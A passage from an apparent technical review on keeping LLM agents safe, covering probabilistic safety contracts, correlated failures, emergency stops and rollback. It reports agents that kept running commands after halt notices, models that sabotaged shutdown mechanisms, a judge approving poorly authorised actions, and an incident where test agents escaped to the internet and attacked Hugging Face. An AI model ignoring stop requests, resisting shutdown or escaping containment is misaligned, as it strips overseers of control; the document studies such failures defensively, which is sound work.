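6. **Don't let the judge override a restriction.** In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Codex's checker rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, mostly because the damage seemed small or reversible. Code should block an action once the judge finds that it lacks authority.

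For an assistant that handles email, payments and files, the result might be:

| Policy | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each recipient's daily transfers under a cap | Rule | The gate has the amounts |
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | Rule | The gate records the revocation |
| Send no personal data to unapproved recipients | Rule for the recipient, judge for the content | Only the content needs interpretation |
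| Delete only the draft files that the request covers | Judge | Requests vary, and a backup limits the harm |
| Delete customer records | Person | Such requests are rare, and a miss could be irreversible |

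## Combining the layers into one probability of safe operation

Each check has its own error rates, but someone deciding whether to put a robot in a care home needs to know how likely the whole system is to operate safely. Bensalem and colleagues calculate this by attaching a probability to each layer's contract and combining the three. Their general approach is sound, but their worked example contains mistakes that change the answer.

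### Contracts with probabilities

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives an example of an assume-guarantee contract for an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid information about authorisation. The guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service supplies the wrong limit and the agent follows it, the shop may lose money, but the agent hasn't broken its contract.

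This contract is all or nothing, which suits a language model badly because its behaviour varies from run to run. Computer scientists had already added probabilities to contracts for other kinds of system. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) is an early version, and Bensalem and colleagues rely on a 2011 paper by Benoît Delahaye, Benoît Caillaud and Axel Legay. As they describe it, a layer meets a contract with probability p if its guarantee Γ holds in that share of the runs in which its assumption A holds:

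P(Γ | A) = p

A designer can also include the probability in the guarantee itself, as *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) does for control systems. For example, a guarantee might be "the temperature stays below the limit with probability 99%".

Let U, O and F be the events that the intent, environment and trajectory guarantees hold during a run. Each layer's contract assumes that the earlier layers' guarantees hold, so the environment layer's contract probability is P(O | U) and the trajectory layer's is P(F | U and O).

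These conditional probabilities can differ from P(O) and P(F), the shares of all runs in which the guarantees hold. Bensalem and colleagues describe a contract's probability as conditional, but their formula defines it as the share of all runs. Mixing the two causes much of the trouble in their example.

### A lower bound and an exact formula

In the example, the intent guarantee holds in 95% of all runs, the environment guarantee in 90% and the trajectory guarantee in 92%. In 1,000 runs, they therefore fail 50, 100 and 80 times respectively.

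The worst case is that no two failures ever fall in the same run. Then 230 runs contain a failure and 770 are safe. This gives a lower bound that needs no assumption about how the failures are related:

P(safe) ≥ P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2 = 0.77

In the best case, every intent and trajectory failure falls in a run where the environment guarantee also fails, so only 100 runs contain a failure and P(safe) is 0.90. If the failures were independent, P(safe) would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.787, close to the bottom of the range.

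The chain rule gives the exact value:

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O)

The chain rule multiplies the share of runs with a sound plan by the share of those runs that stay within the permitted conditions, and then by the share of those in which the motion stays safe. These three factors are the three contract probabilities. The rule holds for any three events, whether or not they are independent.

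"Safe" here means that all three guarantees held. A run that breaks one of them may still harm nobody.

Designers can also use the lower bound to set a budget. If at most one run in 1,000 may break a guarantee, they can divide that 0.1% among the three layers. Bensalem and colleagues add that strengthening one layer can't make up for a weak one. In their example, the environment rate falls to 0.75, and raising the other two to 0.99 brings the lower bound only to 0.73. Their claim holds when the weak layer is below the target, because the whole system can never be safer than its weakest layer, but not in general. If the environment rate fell only to 0.88, the same improvements would raise the lower bound to 0.86.

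The three rates are illustrative. Bensalem and colleagues base them partly on published detection rates, which don't measure how often a guarantee fails across all runs. For example, the environment rate starts from a finding that leading language models fail to recognise about 12% of requests outside their permitted domain. How often the guarantee fails also depends on how often such requests arrive. If 10% of runs started outside the domain and the check missed 12% of those, the guarantee would fail in only 1.2% of runs.

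### Correcting the worked example

Bensalem and colleagues also suppose that each pair of layers fails together in 2% of runs, and that all three fail together in 0.4%. The corrections in the last column below are not in their paper, but they follow from its inputs by simple arithmetic:

| Calculation | Published result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from the three rates | 0.770 | 0.770 |
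| Product, assuming independence | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Bound using pairwise failures | At least 0.830 | Between 0.81 and 0.83 |
| Exact value from all joint failures | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| Exact value from the chain rule | 0.857 | 0.826 |

The pairwise bound is the clearest error, since a lower bound of 0.830 can't be right if the exact value is 0.826. Bensalem and colleagues start with 0.77 and add back the three pairwise overlaps, because the sum of the failure rates counts a run with two failures twice. This gives 0.77 + 0.06 = 0.83. But a run in which all three layers fail belongs to all three pairs, so this step adds it back once too often. If t is the share of such runs,

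P(safe) = 0.83 − t

Since t can't be negative, 0.83 is an upper bound. Since t can't exceed the 2% in which any given pair fails, the lower bound is 0.81.

The error grows as the layers' failures overlap more. If each pair of layers fails together in 3% of runs, the published formula gives 0.86. The intent layer fails in only 5% of runs, so its two 3% overlaps must share at least 1% of runs. This puts t between 0.01 and 0.03, and the true probability of safe operation between 0.83 and 0.85.

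The two exact results disagree because their inputs contradict each other. For the chain rule, Bensalem and colleagues assume that P(O | U) is 0.94 and P(F | U and O) is 0.96. The first value implies that the intent and environment guarantees both hold in 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3% of runs and both fail in 4.3%, but elsewhere in the example they both fail in 2%.

With 2%, both guarantees hold in 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 + 0.02 = 87% of runs. The conditional probabilities are then

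P(O | U) = 0.87 / 0.95 ≈ 0.916
P(F | U and O) = 0.826 / 0.87 ≈ 0.949

and the chain rule gives 0.826, matching the other exact formula.

With consistent inputs, the main benefit that Bensalem and colleagues report shrinks from seven percentage points to about four. They compare 0.857 with the independent product of 0.787 and attribute the gain to the intent layer, which filters out plans that would have caused problems later.

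### When every check must hold and when one is enough

Correlated failures raise the combined probability of safe operation in this example because all three guarantees must hold. If two failures occur in the same run, one run fails instead of two.

The opposite is true if several checks guard against the same hazard and any one of them can stop it. Then harm occurs only when all of them fail together. Suppose two checks each fail in 10% of runs:

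| Runs in which both fail | Success if both must hold | Success if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 1% (independent) | 81% | 99% |
| 5% | 85% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |

Moving down the table, the last column falls by the same amount as the middle column rises. In both cases, the difference from independence is the covariance of the two failures, which is their joint probability minus the product of their separate probabilities.

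Bensalem and colleagues warn that more frequent joint failures make their pairwise bound look better while the true risk rises. The warning is wrong for the figure they calculate if each layer's own failure rate stays the same, but it is right for a hazard that several layers are supposed to stop.

They also treat the same relationship in the chain rule as both a benefit (filtering by the intent layer) and a danger (correlated failure). P(O | U) is higher than P(O) exactly when runs with a bad plan are also more likely to leave the permitted conditions.

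Real systems contain both arrangements. The care-home robot needs both an authorised plan and a safe trajectory, and neither can replace the other. But at PocketOS, either an intent check or an environment check could have blocked the deletion. If the system's probability of safe operation required every guarantee to hold, that run would count as a failure even if one check had saved the database. A designer should therefore calculate a separate probability for each serious hazard, using only the checks that could stop it.

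### How often models fail together

The Swiss cheese model of safety depends on different layers having different weaknesses. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested a similar assumption for pairs of agents on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code scored the results. In each task, one agent handed its work to another. The first always used Mistral Small 24B. The second used the same model, a smaller Mistral model, or Google's Gemma 3 12B.

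With the same model in both roles, the first agent failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Both succeeded on 59.7%, compared with an expected 38.1%. Multiplying the separate rates would therefore understate how often both succeed and how often both fail by about 22 points each.

A different model made joint failure less likely, but nowhere near independent:

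| Second agent | Share of failed tasks on which both agents failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90% | 784 |
| Smaller model, same company | 74% | 131 |
| Model from another company | 79% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. If the failures were independent, the ratio would be 1. Changing the company as well as the model made no significant difference to this ratio. The middle row has the lowest share of joint failures mainly because the smaller model often failed alone.

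Some of this association may come from the handoff, since bad work from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But when agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's output, two copies of one model both failed on 83% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Task difficulty probably explains part of this overlap, because any model of this size would fail the hardest tasks.

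These agents were doing tasks, not judging actions, so a designer shouldn't use the percentages as estimates for a pair of guardrails. They show that a second judge can add much less protection than its miss rate suggests. If two judges each miss 10% of dangerous deletions, a designer who assumes independence expects 1% to get past both, but the real figure could be close to 10% if the judges share most of their misses.

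Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different language models in different layers, and basing the trajectory check on equations of motion that share nothing with the language model. The experiment only partly supports the first suggestion. The second seems more promising, because a barrier function doesn't interpret language and so shouldn't repeat a language model's misreading of a sentence. However, both layers may still receive the same faulty sensor reading.

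### Why the rates are hard to estimate

The formulas need rates for the system as the designer will use it. To measure P(U), someone has to establish whether each plan was authorised. They can't rely on the layer's own verdicts, because a check that misses a violation records it as a success.

The steps of a run also depend on one another, because the model reads its earlier actions before choosing the next. Counting whole runs, as in Ray's episode calibration, avoids this problem but leaves fewer data points.

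Bensalem and colleagues also point out that the same instruction can produce different plans. This variation is harmless by itself, because the odds can still be estimated, as with dice. Estimating them becomes difficult when the odds change, or when one run affects the next through the agent's memory or a shared database.

The odds will change if the care home opens a new wing, the caregivers start giving longer orders, or the supplier updates the language model. After a model update, the contracts can stay the same, but Bensalem and colleagues say the designer must estimate every probability again. If a layer has no failures in n independent runs, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so after each update it takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

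Estimation errors also add up. If each of the three rates in the example might be two percentage points too high, the lower bound falls from 0.77 to 0.71.

Bensalem and colleagues review several statistical methods that could help. Some allow for dependence between the steps of a sequence, though one group of these requires the designer to know how quickly the dependence fades. A form of conformal prediction gives weaker guarantees as new data move away from the old. Survival analysis, which doctors use to study how long patients live, can estimate how long a model will run before its first unsafe output. None of these methods handles dependence, several layers and shared models together, so Bensalem and colleagues call their formulas a target for certification and do not claim that a designer can already certify a system with them.

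### Bounds that don't assume independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues offer two methods that solve parts of the problem.

The first method considers every pattern of joint success and failure that fits the measured rates, and finds the lowest possible chance that all components succeed. This lower bound can be useless if only the components' separate success rates are known. For example, if four components each succeed 75% of the time, their guaranteed joint success rate is zero, because their failures could be spread so that every run contains one.

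Measuring how often components succeed together raises this lower bound. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 717 tasks, and four copies of one model all succeeded on 53.3% of them. Using each copy's success rate and the rate at which each pair succeeded together, they could guarantee with 95% confidence that all four would succeed at least 24.6% of the time. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this bound to 41.2%.

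But the four agents had worked on the same tasks, so it was possible to count the tasks on which all four succeeded. That count would support a lower bound of about 50%. If a designer can run the whole system, counting its safe runs is simpler and gives a better result. Combining separate measurements is more useful when a full test is too dangerous or expensive.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also show why fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence can be risky. They built a case with three components whose separate and pairwise success rates matched the model's perfectly, but whose true joint success rate was 33.0%, not the 39.2% the model gave. A lower bound from the fitted model should have been correct 95% of the time, but it was correct in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and 1% of trials with 2,000. The bound failed more often with more tasks because the extra data made the estimate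 more precise without correcting the model's error.

The second method lets a team check the results as often as it likes, which matters because a team that stops when the numbers look good will eventually be misled by chance. The method works like a series of bets against the claim that the system succeeds at most 80% of the time. The team starts with a stake of 1. With one suitable setting, each success multiplies the stake by 1.125 and each failure halves it. The team certifies the system if the stake reaches 20, which takes 26 successes in a row or a longer series with some failures.

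If each run's chance of success is at most 80%, whatever happened in earlier runs, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In simulations with the chance set at exactly 80%, the stake reached 20 in at most 4.7% of 8,000 series. The method works even if runs affect one another. It needs no assumption about how the layers fail, because it applies to the whole system's results.

The certificate does not account for drift. Reaching 20 is evidence that the success rate was above 80% at some point, not that it still is. Bhardwaj and colleagues designed the certificate to be permanent, and in one test it remained in force through 340 consecutive failures. They state that a certificate covers only the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that the team tested. A team would need to start a new test after any of these changed, and use a separate monitor to detect gradual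 drift.

### Contracts that allow recovery

The guarantees described so far either hold throughout a run or fail. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, allows some rules to fail briefly. For example, a hard rule forbids a financial adviser agent from ever revealing personal data, while a soft rule requires a professional tone but allows a lapse if the agent soon recovers.

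An agent satisfies such a contract with parameters p, δ and k if both of these hold:

- With probability at least p, it obeys every hard rule at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below 1 − δ, that share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose there are ten soft rules, δ is 0.1 and k is 3. The agent may break one soft rule at a time. If it breaks two at once, it has three steps to get back to breaking at most one. Bensalem and colleagues instead describe δ as a level of confidence and k as the length of the period the contract covers.

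Recovery can make a large difference over a long session. If an agent has a 99% chance of complying at each of 100 independent steps, it has only a 36.6% chance of complying at all of them. If it also recovers from 95% of its violations, the chance of at least one unrecovered violation is at most 5% (100 × 0.01 × 0.05). Recovery helps only with soft rules, because a single violation of a hard rule breaks the contract.

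For a chain of agents, Bhardwaj multiplies the probabilities that each agent complies and each handoff succeeds. Five agents at 95% and four handoffs at 98% give 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 71.4%. Bhardwaj warned that this figure would be too high if the agents shared a model. The later paper concludes the opposite, that the figure is too low when every agent must succeed and their failures tend to coincide.

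The experiments provide less support than the paper's summary suggests. Bhardwaj had seven models act as financial advisers in 420 six-turn sessions, half of them under a contract. The system detected between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations per session with the contract, which Bhardwaj interprets as violations that go unnoticed without one. But Bhardwaj also ran the no-contract sessions through the same evaluator, which found at most 0.3 violations per session. If the same violations had occurred in those sessions, the evaluator should have found them. Either the agents broke more soft rules when they had a contract, or the two measurements weren't comparable.

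The reported hard compliance of 88% to 100% is the average share of hard rules that the agents obeyed, so it is not an estimate of p either. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% on this measure but committed an average of 1.93 hard violations per session, and one violation breaks the contract. A designer who used 0.946 as p in the chain rule could greatly overestimate the system's safety.

Bhardwaj also models an agent's drift from its contract as a random process that enforcement repeatedly reduces, so that the average drift settles at a steady level. In 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2's drift score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns, then rose to 0.169 by the last turn. The score remained below the alert threshold, but the sessions were too short to show whether it would settle.

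### Combining proofs with tests

A designer doesn't have to estimate every probability by testing. *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool for checking physical systems that contain learned components, breaks a system into parts, allows a mathematical proof for one part and tests for another, and combines the results. On two example systems, it gave a stronger result than the same number of tests alone, provided that some reasonable assumptions held.

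Bensalem and colleagues consider ScenicProver the closest existing model for what they want, but nobody has yet extended it to the changing behaviour of language models. Engineers could prove that a barrier function keeps the care-home robot at a safe distance as long as its sensors and brakes perform within stated limits. They could then use their test runs for the intent and environment checks, which have no such proof. If the trajectory guarantee always held under those conditions, the corrected figure for the whole system would rise from 0.826 to 0.87. The engineers would still need to estimate how often the sensors and brakes stay within their limits.

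## Stopping a running agent

A gate checks one action at a time, but sometimes a person needs to halt the whole run because someone has hijacked the agent or it has misunderstood the task. An agent is interruptible if people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse it at any point, and if it cannot tamper with the controls they use to do so. Halting an agent doesn't undo its earlier actions, so reversal is a separate problem.

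The term goes back to *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper on reinforcement learning by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. According to Perez's summary of the paper in *The Law of Stop* (2026), repeated human interruptions can lead a learner to avoid or seek them, and only some learning algorithms can be made safe against this. An LLM agent usually learns nothing permanent during a task, but it poses a more immediate problem because it can read a request to stop and carry on anyway.

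### Asking the agent to stop

An operator can ask the model to stop, or can remove its ability to act. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested both.

In the main test of asking, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini checked the health of a server by running commands that read its disk use, memory and load. After the agent's first or second command, a notice told it to issue no more commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation:

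| Where the notice appeared | Runs | Agent mentioned the halt | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Conversation | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Neither model stopped in any run, whether the notice came after the first command or the second. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the check. Agents that received the notice in the conversation tended to finish the work and then mention that someone had asked them to stop. The two timings were only one command apart, so the test provides little evidence of how an agent would respond late in a long task.

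Ignoring the notice in the command output may not be a fault, because an agent that ignores instructions in tool output is also harder to hijack by prompt injection. The agents that acknowledged the notice in the conversation and kept going are harder to excuse, because the task only involved reading data and they had nothing to clean up before stopping.

Other models may behave differently. When Munirathinam repeated the test with the halt notice in the command output after the second command, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs and GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Gemini finished all ten control runs, which had no notice, so it was responding to the notice. These are fairly old models, and an operator would have to measure compliance again for each new model.

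The OpenAI models withdrew more often before starting a task than partway through it. When a notice at login said that the server was off limits to automated agents, GPT-4o withdrew in 15 of 20 runs and GPT-4o-mini in all 20. Munirathinam attributes the difference to the agents' tendency to finish a task once they have begun it. The login notice also gave a reason, a ban on automated access to a production system, which may have influenced the models more than an operator's unexplained request.

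Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish their task, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. In another benchmark, built from realistic and harmless scenarios, the rate of resistance was about 16%. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 16 kinds of unsafe behaviour and found that mishandling an interruption was one of the less common. These lower rates are reassuring about everyday work, but an emergency stop has to work when the agent is behaving abnormally.

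### Removing the ability to act

Munirathinam tested the alternative by putting a small program around the agent's loop. It scanned each tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop as soon as it found one, before the model could choose another step. On a simulated task with six models, it stopped all 120 runs that contained a notice and none of the 60 that didn't. Without the program, the models stopped on their own in 28 of 120 runs, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those. The perfect score follows from the design, as Munirathinam acknowledges, so it mainly shows that the program worked with real models.

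A weakness of this program is that anyone who can write the notice into a file or web page can stop the agent. A stop command should therefore come through a separate channel, and software outside the model should check who sent it and whether they have the authority. Perez describes an agent that, without such a check, shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

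Ending the loop also leaves running whatever the agent has already set in motion. Perez lists six places to stop an agentic system, ranging from the model to the power supply, and argues that no single one stops everything. Someone operating an agent might use a list like this:

| Place | How to stop it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation | Refuse further requests to the model | Tool calls already issued and programs already started |
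| Tool gate | Block every new call | Calls already allowed, and actions that bypass the gate |
| Credentials | Revoke keys and close sessions | Work that another service has already accepted |
| Processes | Kill the agent's program and everything it started | Copies on other machines, or a replacement that starts automatically |
| Queued jobs | Cancel scheduled tasks and unsent messages | Jobs that have already begun |
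| Other agents | Stop every agent that received part of the task | Agents missing from the list, and their own jobs |

Blocking only some of an agent's tools is weaker still, because its program may retry or find another route.

The order of the steps matters too, because killing the agent's process first may destroy the only list of its queued jobs. A better sequence is to close the gate, save the state, revoke the agent's credentials, cancel its jobs and delegated work, and then end its processes. The program that does this needs its own credentials, because revoking the agent's would otherwise leave it unable to cancel the jobs. It should also confirm that activity has stopped in each place. In an emergency, stopping quickly may matter more than keeping good records.

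A stop can't replace a gate. The PocketOS deletion was a single request that took nine seconds, so nobody could have reacted in time.

### A transfer halted halfway

Suppose an agent is moving £500 between accounts at two banks. It asks the sender's bank to debit the money and then asks the recipient's bank to credit it. An operator halts the agent between the two requests:

| Moment | Sender | Recipient | Total |
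|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | £2,000 | £300 | £2,300 |
| Halted after the debit | £1,500 | £300 | £1,800 |
| Restarted from a point before the debit, then completed | £1,000 | £800 | £1,800 |

The halt leaves £500 in neither account, and a careless restart takes another £500 from the sender. If both accounts were in one database, the debit and credit could be a single operation that happens completely or not at all. Separate banks usually offer no such operation, so the agent's software has to handle transfers that stop halfway.

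The double debit is a realistic danger because of how agent software saves its progress. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes frameworks that store checkpoints, which are saved copies of a run's state. One framework restarts from a boundary between steps and runs every later step again, including its tool calls. Another, CrewAI, skips tasks that its checkpoint records as complete, but by default it saves a checkpoint only when a task finishes. If the whole transfer is one task, a halt after the debit happens before that checkpoint is saved, so resuming could repeat the debit.

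To prevent this, the software can give the transfer a unique identifier and record each step outside the agent's process. After a halt, it checks with the first bank whether a debit with that identifier went through, and if so, it sends only the credit. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) provides some evidence that both precautions matter. Agents recovered from a broken connection when the underlying call survived only if they could resume that same call, and they recovered from the loss of the process only if its state had been saved elsewhere. Both effects appeared in every matched comparison, though the experiment was built around these two failures.

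The agent must also halt in a safe state, and which state is safe depends on the reason for the halt. Suppose a transfer has debited the sender but not yet credited the recipient. If the operator only wants to restart a server, the software should send the credit and then stop. If the operator suspects that the recipient is a fraudster, sending the credit would complete the fraud, so the money should stay in a holding account until a person decides where it goes. Designers must therefore mark the points where each multi-step action can safely stop and specify what should happen if a halt comes at any other point. Ordinary code should carry out these steps, since the agent may be the reason for the halt.

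Stopping a machine takes the same planning. Perez notes that machinery standards distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing it to a controlled stop first. In a chemical plant, an abrupt shutdown can cause the gas release it was meant to prevent. If the care-home robot is handing a resident a glass, it should withdraw its arm before shutting down, but if the arm is pressing on someone, it must release the pressure at once.

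A halted run also needs conditions for resuming. Tallam defines a pause as a saved execution state with a resume condition, an optional time limit and a token that allows the run to continue. In this definition, the run resumes when the condition is met or the time limit expires. Resuming on expiry is reasonable if the agent is waiting for a slow routine check, but it would be dangerous after a safety halt, because the agent would continue if nobody answered. After a safety halt, expiry should cancel the run once the software has dealt with any unfinished steps.

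For the transfer, the conditions might be that the first bank has confirmed the debit, the user's approval is still valid, and a person has cleared the recipient. The gate should then repeat its environment check, since the accounts may have changed during the pause. Similarly, a safe agent in the scenarios of Jia and colleagues' benchmark holds or cancels its queued work, keeps a checkpoint and waits for explicit clearance.

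### Responses short of a full stop

A full stop wastes work and can leave tasks half finished, so weaker evidence of trouble calls for a milder response. A designer could use a scale like the one below, with triggers adjusted to the agent's job:

| Response | What it does | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Limits the number of calls per minute | The agent makes calls three times as fast as usual |
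| Restrict | Allows only reading and drafting | The gate can't tell staging from production |
| Pause | Saves the state and waits | An approval has expired |
| Isolate | Revokes credentials and cuts the network, but keeps the process for inspection | The agent uses a key that has nothing to do with its task |
| Terminate | Ends all processes, jobs and delegated agents | The agent tries to disable its monitor, or activity continues after isolation |

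The responses needn't come in this order. An agent that tries to disable its monitor should go straight to termination.

The software has to enforce even the mildest response, slowing the agent down. Munirathinam also tested a login notice that asked agents to proceed slowly, but it did not measurably change how many commands they ran. A language model has no built-in way to measure how fast it is making requests, but a gate can count them.

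Each trigger will sometimes fire needlessly or fail to fire when it should. Needless throttling delays the agent by a few minutes, but needless termination can waste hours of work, so the designer can set a lower threshold for throttling.

### When the user changes the goal

People often want to redirect an agent without ending the task. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied this with 165 web tasks, such as shopping, using maps and managing code. The agent began with an incomplete or mistaken request. A new message then arrived about 60% of the way through, measured by the length of an earlier uninterrupted run. The message did one of three things:

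- **Addition:** it supplied a missing requirement.
- **Revision:** it corrected a mistake.
- **Retraction:** it withdrew an unnecessary detail.

The researchers tested six models and scored them against the final request. After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 55% of tasks, compared with 13% without the message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 44%, and Mistral Large 3, the weakest, in less than a quarter. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message. After a revision, Opus succeeded in 54% of tasks, compared with 2% without the message. Retractions made less difference, because an agent that never received one could often reach the right answer anyway.

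These figures show that the models used the new information, but not how much the interruption itself hurt. Opus may have failed many of the remaining tasks because they were hard. Measuring the effect of the interruption would require a comparison with agents that had the complete request from the start. In a further test, Opus succeeded in 21% of tasks with one message and 42% with three. Each message contained information the agent needed, so the improvement doesn't mean that more interruptions help.

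In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum. The agent could acknowledge the new starting point and still report times for the old one, because it had not changed the "From" field on the map page. In the successful run, it edited the field and recalculated the route.

To reduce this risk, the software around the agent can pause the run when the user changes the goal, update the intent record from the user's own words, and cancel queued calls that served the old goal. Before the agent continues, the environment check should cover anything left over from the earlier request, such as a half-completed form or, for an agent that makes purchases, an order for the wrong item.

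### Stops from outside and the law

An operator may not know that its agent needs to be stopped. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal security test found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the attack and blocked it, as Perez recounts, but did not know where it came from. OpenAI took four days to work out that its own agents were responsible. Services that agents can reach therefore need their own way to block them.

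Lawmakers have begun to require stopping mechanisms. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to let human overseers interrupt a system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". These duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Perez points out that the Act doesn't specify what a safe state is or how to reach one, which is the hardest part of the transfer example. The Act also gives no public authority the power to use the button.

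A Democratic and a Republican member of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a risky model action that the developer did not intend. The bill would require developers to preserve the model and its activity data after a stop, but Perez notes that it sets no conditions for resuming. Congress had not passed the bill by late November, when Lieu was seeking a vote before the end of the session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted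 Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contain binding stopping requirements: the EU AI Act, one Californian law, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Only three of the seven provide for stopping a system in operation, while the others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it. None of the forty provides for a halt at several places at once, or specifies who may restart a system and on what evidence.

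Legal authority to stop an agent would not be enough without the technical means to do it. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI, and found 35 involving autonomous systems where a stop had been possible in principle but nobody had provided for it. In 30 of these, the technical means were missing. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the finding is stronger for physical machines than for software agents.

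## Undoing what an agent has done

An operator can deal with an agent's unwanted action through rollback, which restores the state before the action, or through compensation, which offsets the action with a new one, such as a refund. Which is possible depends mostly on where the action had its effects.

### What there is to restore

An agent's work changes its own memory, the files and processes on its machine, and the records of outside services.

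Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Revisable by Design* that software can always roll back an agent's memory by cutting its context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse changes to the world. Cutting the context doesn't remove every trace, however. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that traces survive in the saved transcript, in notes the agent keeps for later sessions, and in the cache where the model's server stores intermediate calculations. They cite an audit of open-weight models in which a cache left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

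Undoing changes to local files and processes requires a saved copy. If the operator rewinds only the conversation, the agent loses its record of editing a file, but the edit remains. The Crab system saves a copy after each turn that changes files or processes. Shah and Kathrotia report that it restored local state where rewinding the conversation had failed.

Actions on outside services are the hardest to undo, because an operator can't restore a bank's ledger or a customer's inbox from a backup. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents' lasting state and found more work on storing and retrieving that state than on recovering it.

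### Snapshots, staging and compensation

A snapshot is a copy taken before an action. It works well for files and databases that the operator controls, if it includes everything the action changes.

With staging, the agent instead prepares its changes in a separate place, and they take effect only after a check. Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS case, already had a feature that collects changes to a project and shows them for review before they go live. Shah and Kathrotia describe Cordon, which holds an agent's outgoing actions in a buffer until it has validated them, and report that this reduced irreversible mistakes. Staging is less useful when the agent needs the real result of one action, such as a booking reference, before it can take the next.

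When the agent has to act on outside services as it goes, the remaining option is compensation. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the standard method, the saga pattern, in 1987. A long job becomes a series of steps, T₁ to Tₙ, and each step has a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to agents. In its main example, an agent books a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system can cancel the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. It works backwards because later bookings usually depend on earlier ones. The traveller still has to pay cancellation fees, so the bookings aren't completely undone. SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on which, so the agent only has to replan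 the affected part of the trip.

Chang and Geng's experiments used planning problems rather than live bookings. In one, a family had to cook and collect relatives in time for a 6 p.m. dinner, and then one flight was delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for a one-hour drive, and moved dinner to 6:30. SagaLLM stores the constraints outside the model and has separate agents check the new plan against them. These results support the claim that agents lose track of constraints more strongly than the claim that compensation works when a real hotel refuses a cancellation.

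STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services, routinely uses undo in its work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains that STRATUS treats each attempted repair as a transaction. It saves a checkpoint and keeps a stack of the actions it takes. It then uses a single measure of severity to decide whether to keep the repair or have an undo agent reverse the stack. If a restart increased the number of failing services from three to five, for example, STRATUS could reverse it and try something else. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) lists this kind of rollback as a practice for reliable agents, but notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. The mechanism also protects only what the severity measure counts, so STRATUS could still treat a repair that deleted old logs as an improvement.

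### Five classes of reversibility

A gate can use reversibility before an action as well as after it, by letting the agent do freely what it can undo and asking about the rest. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for this purpose:

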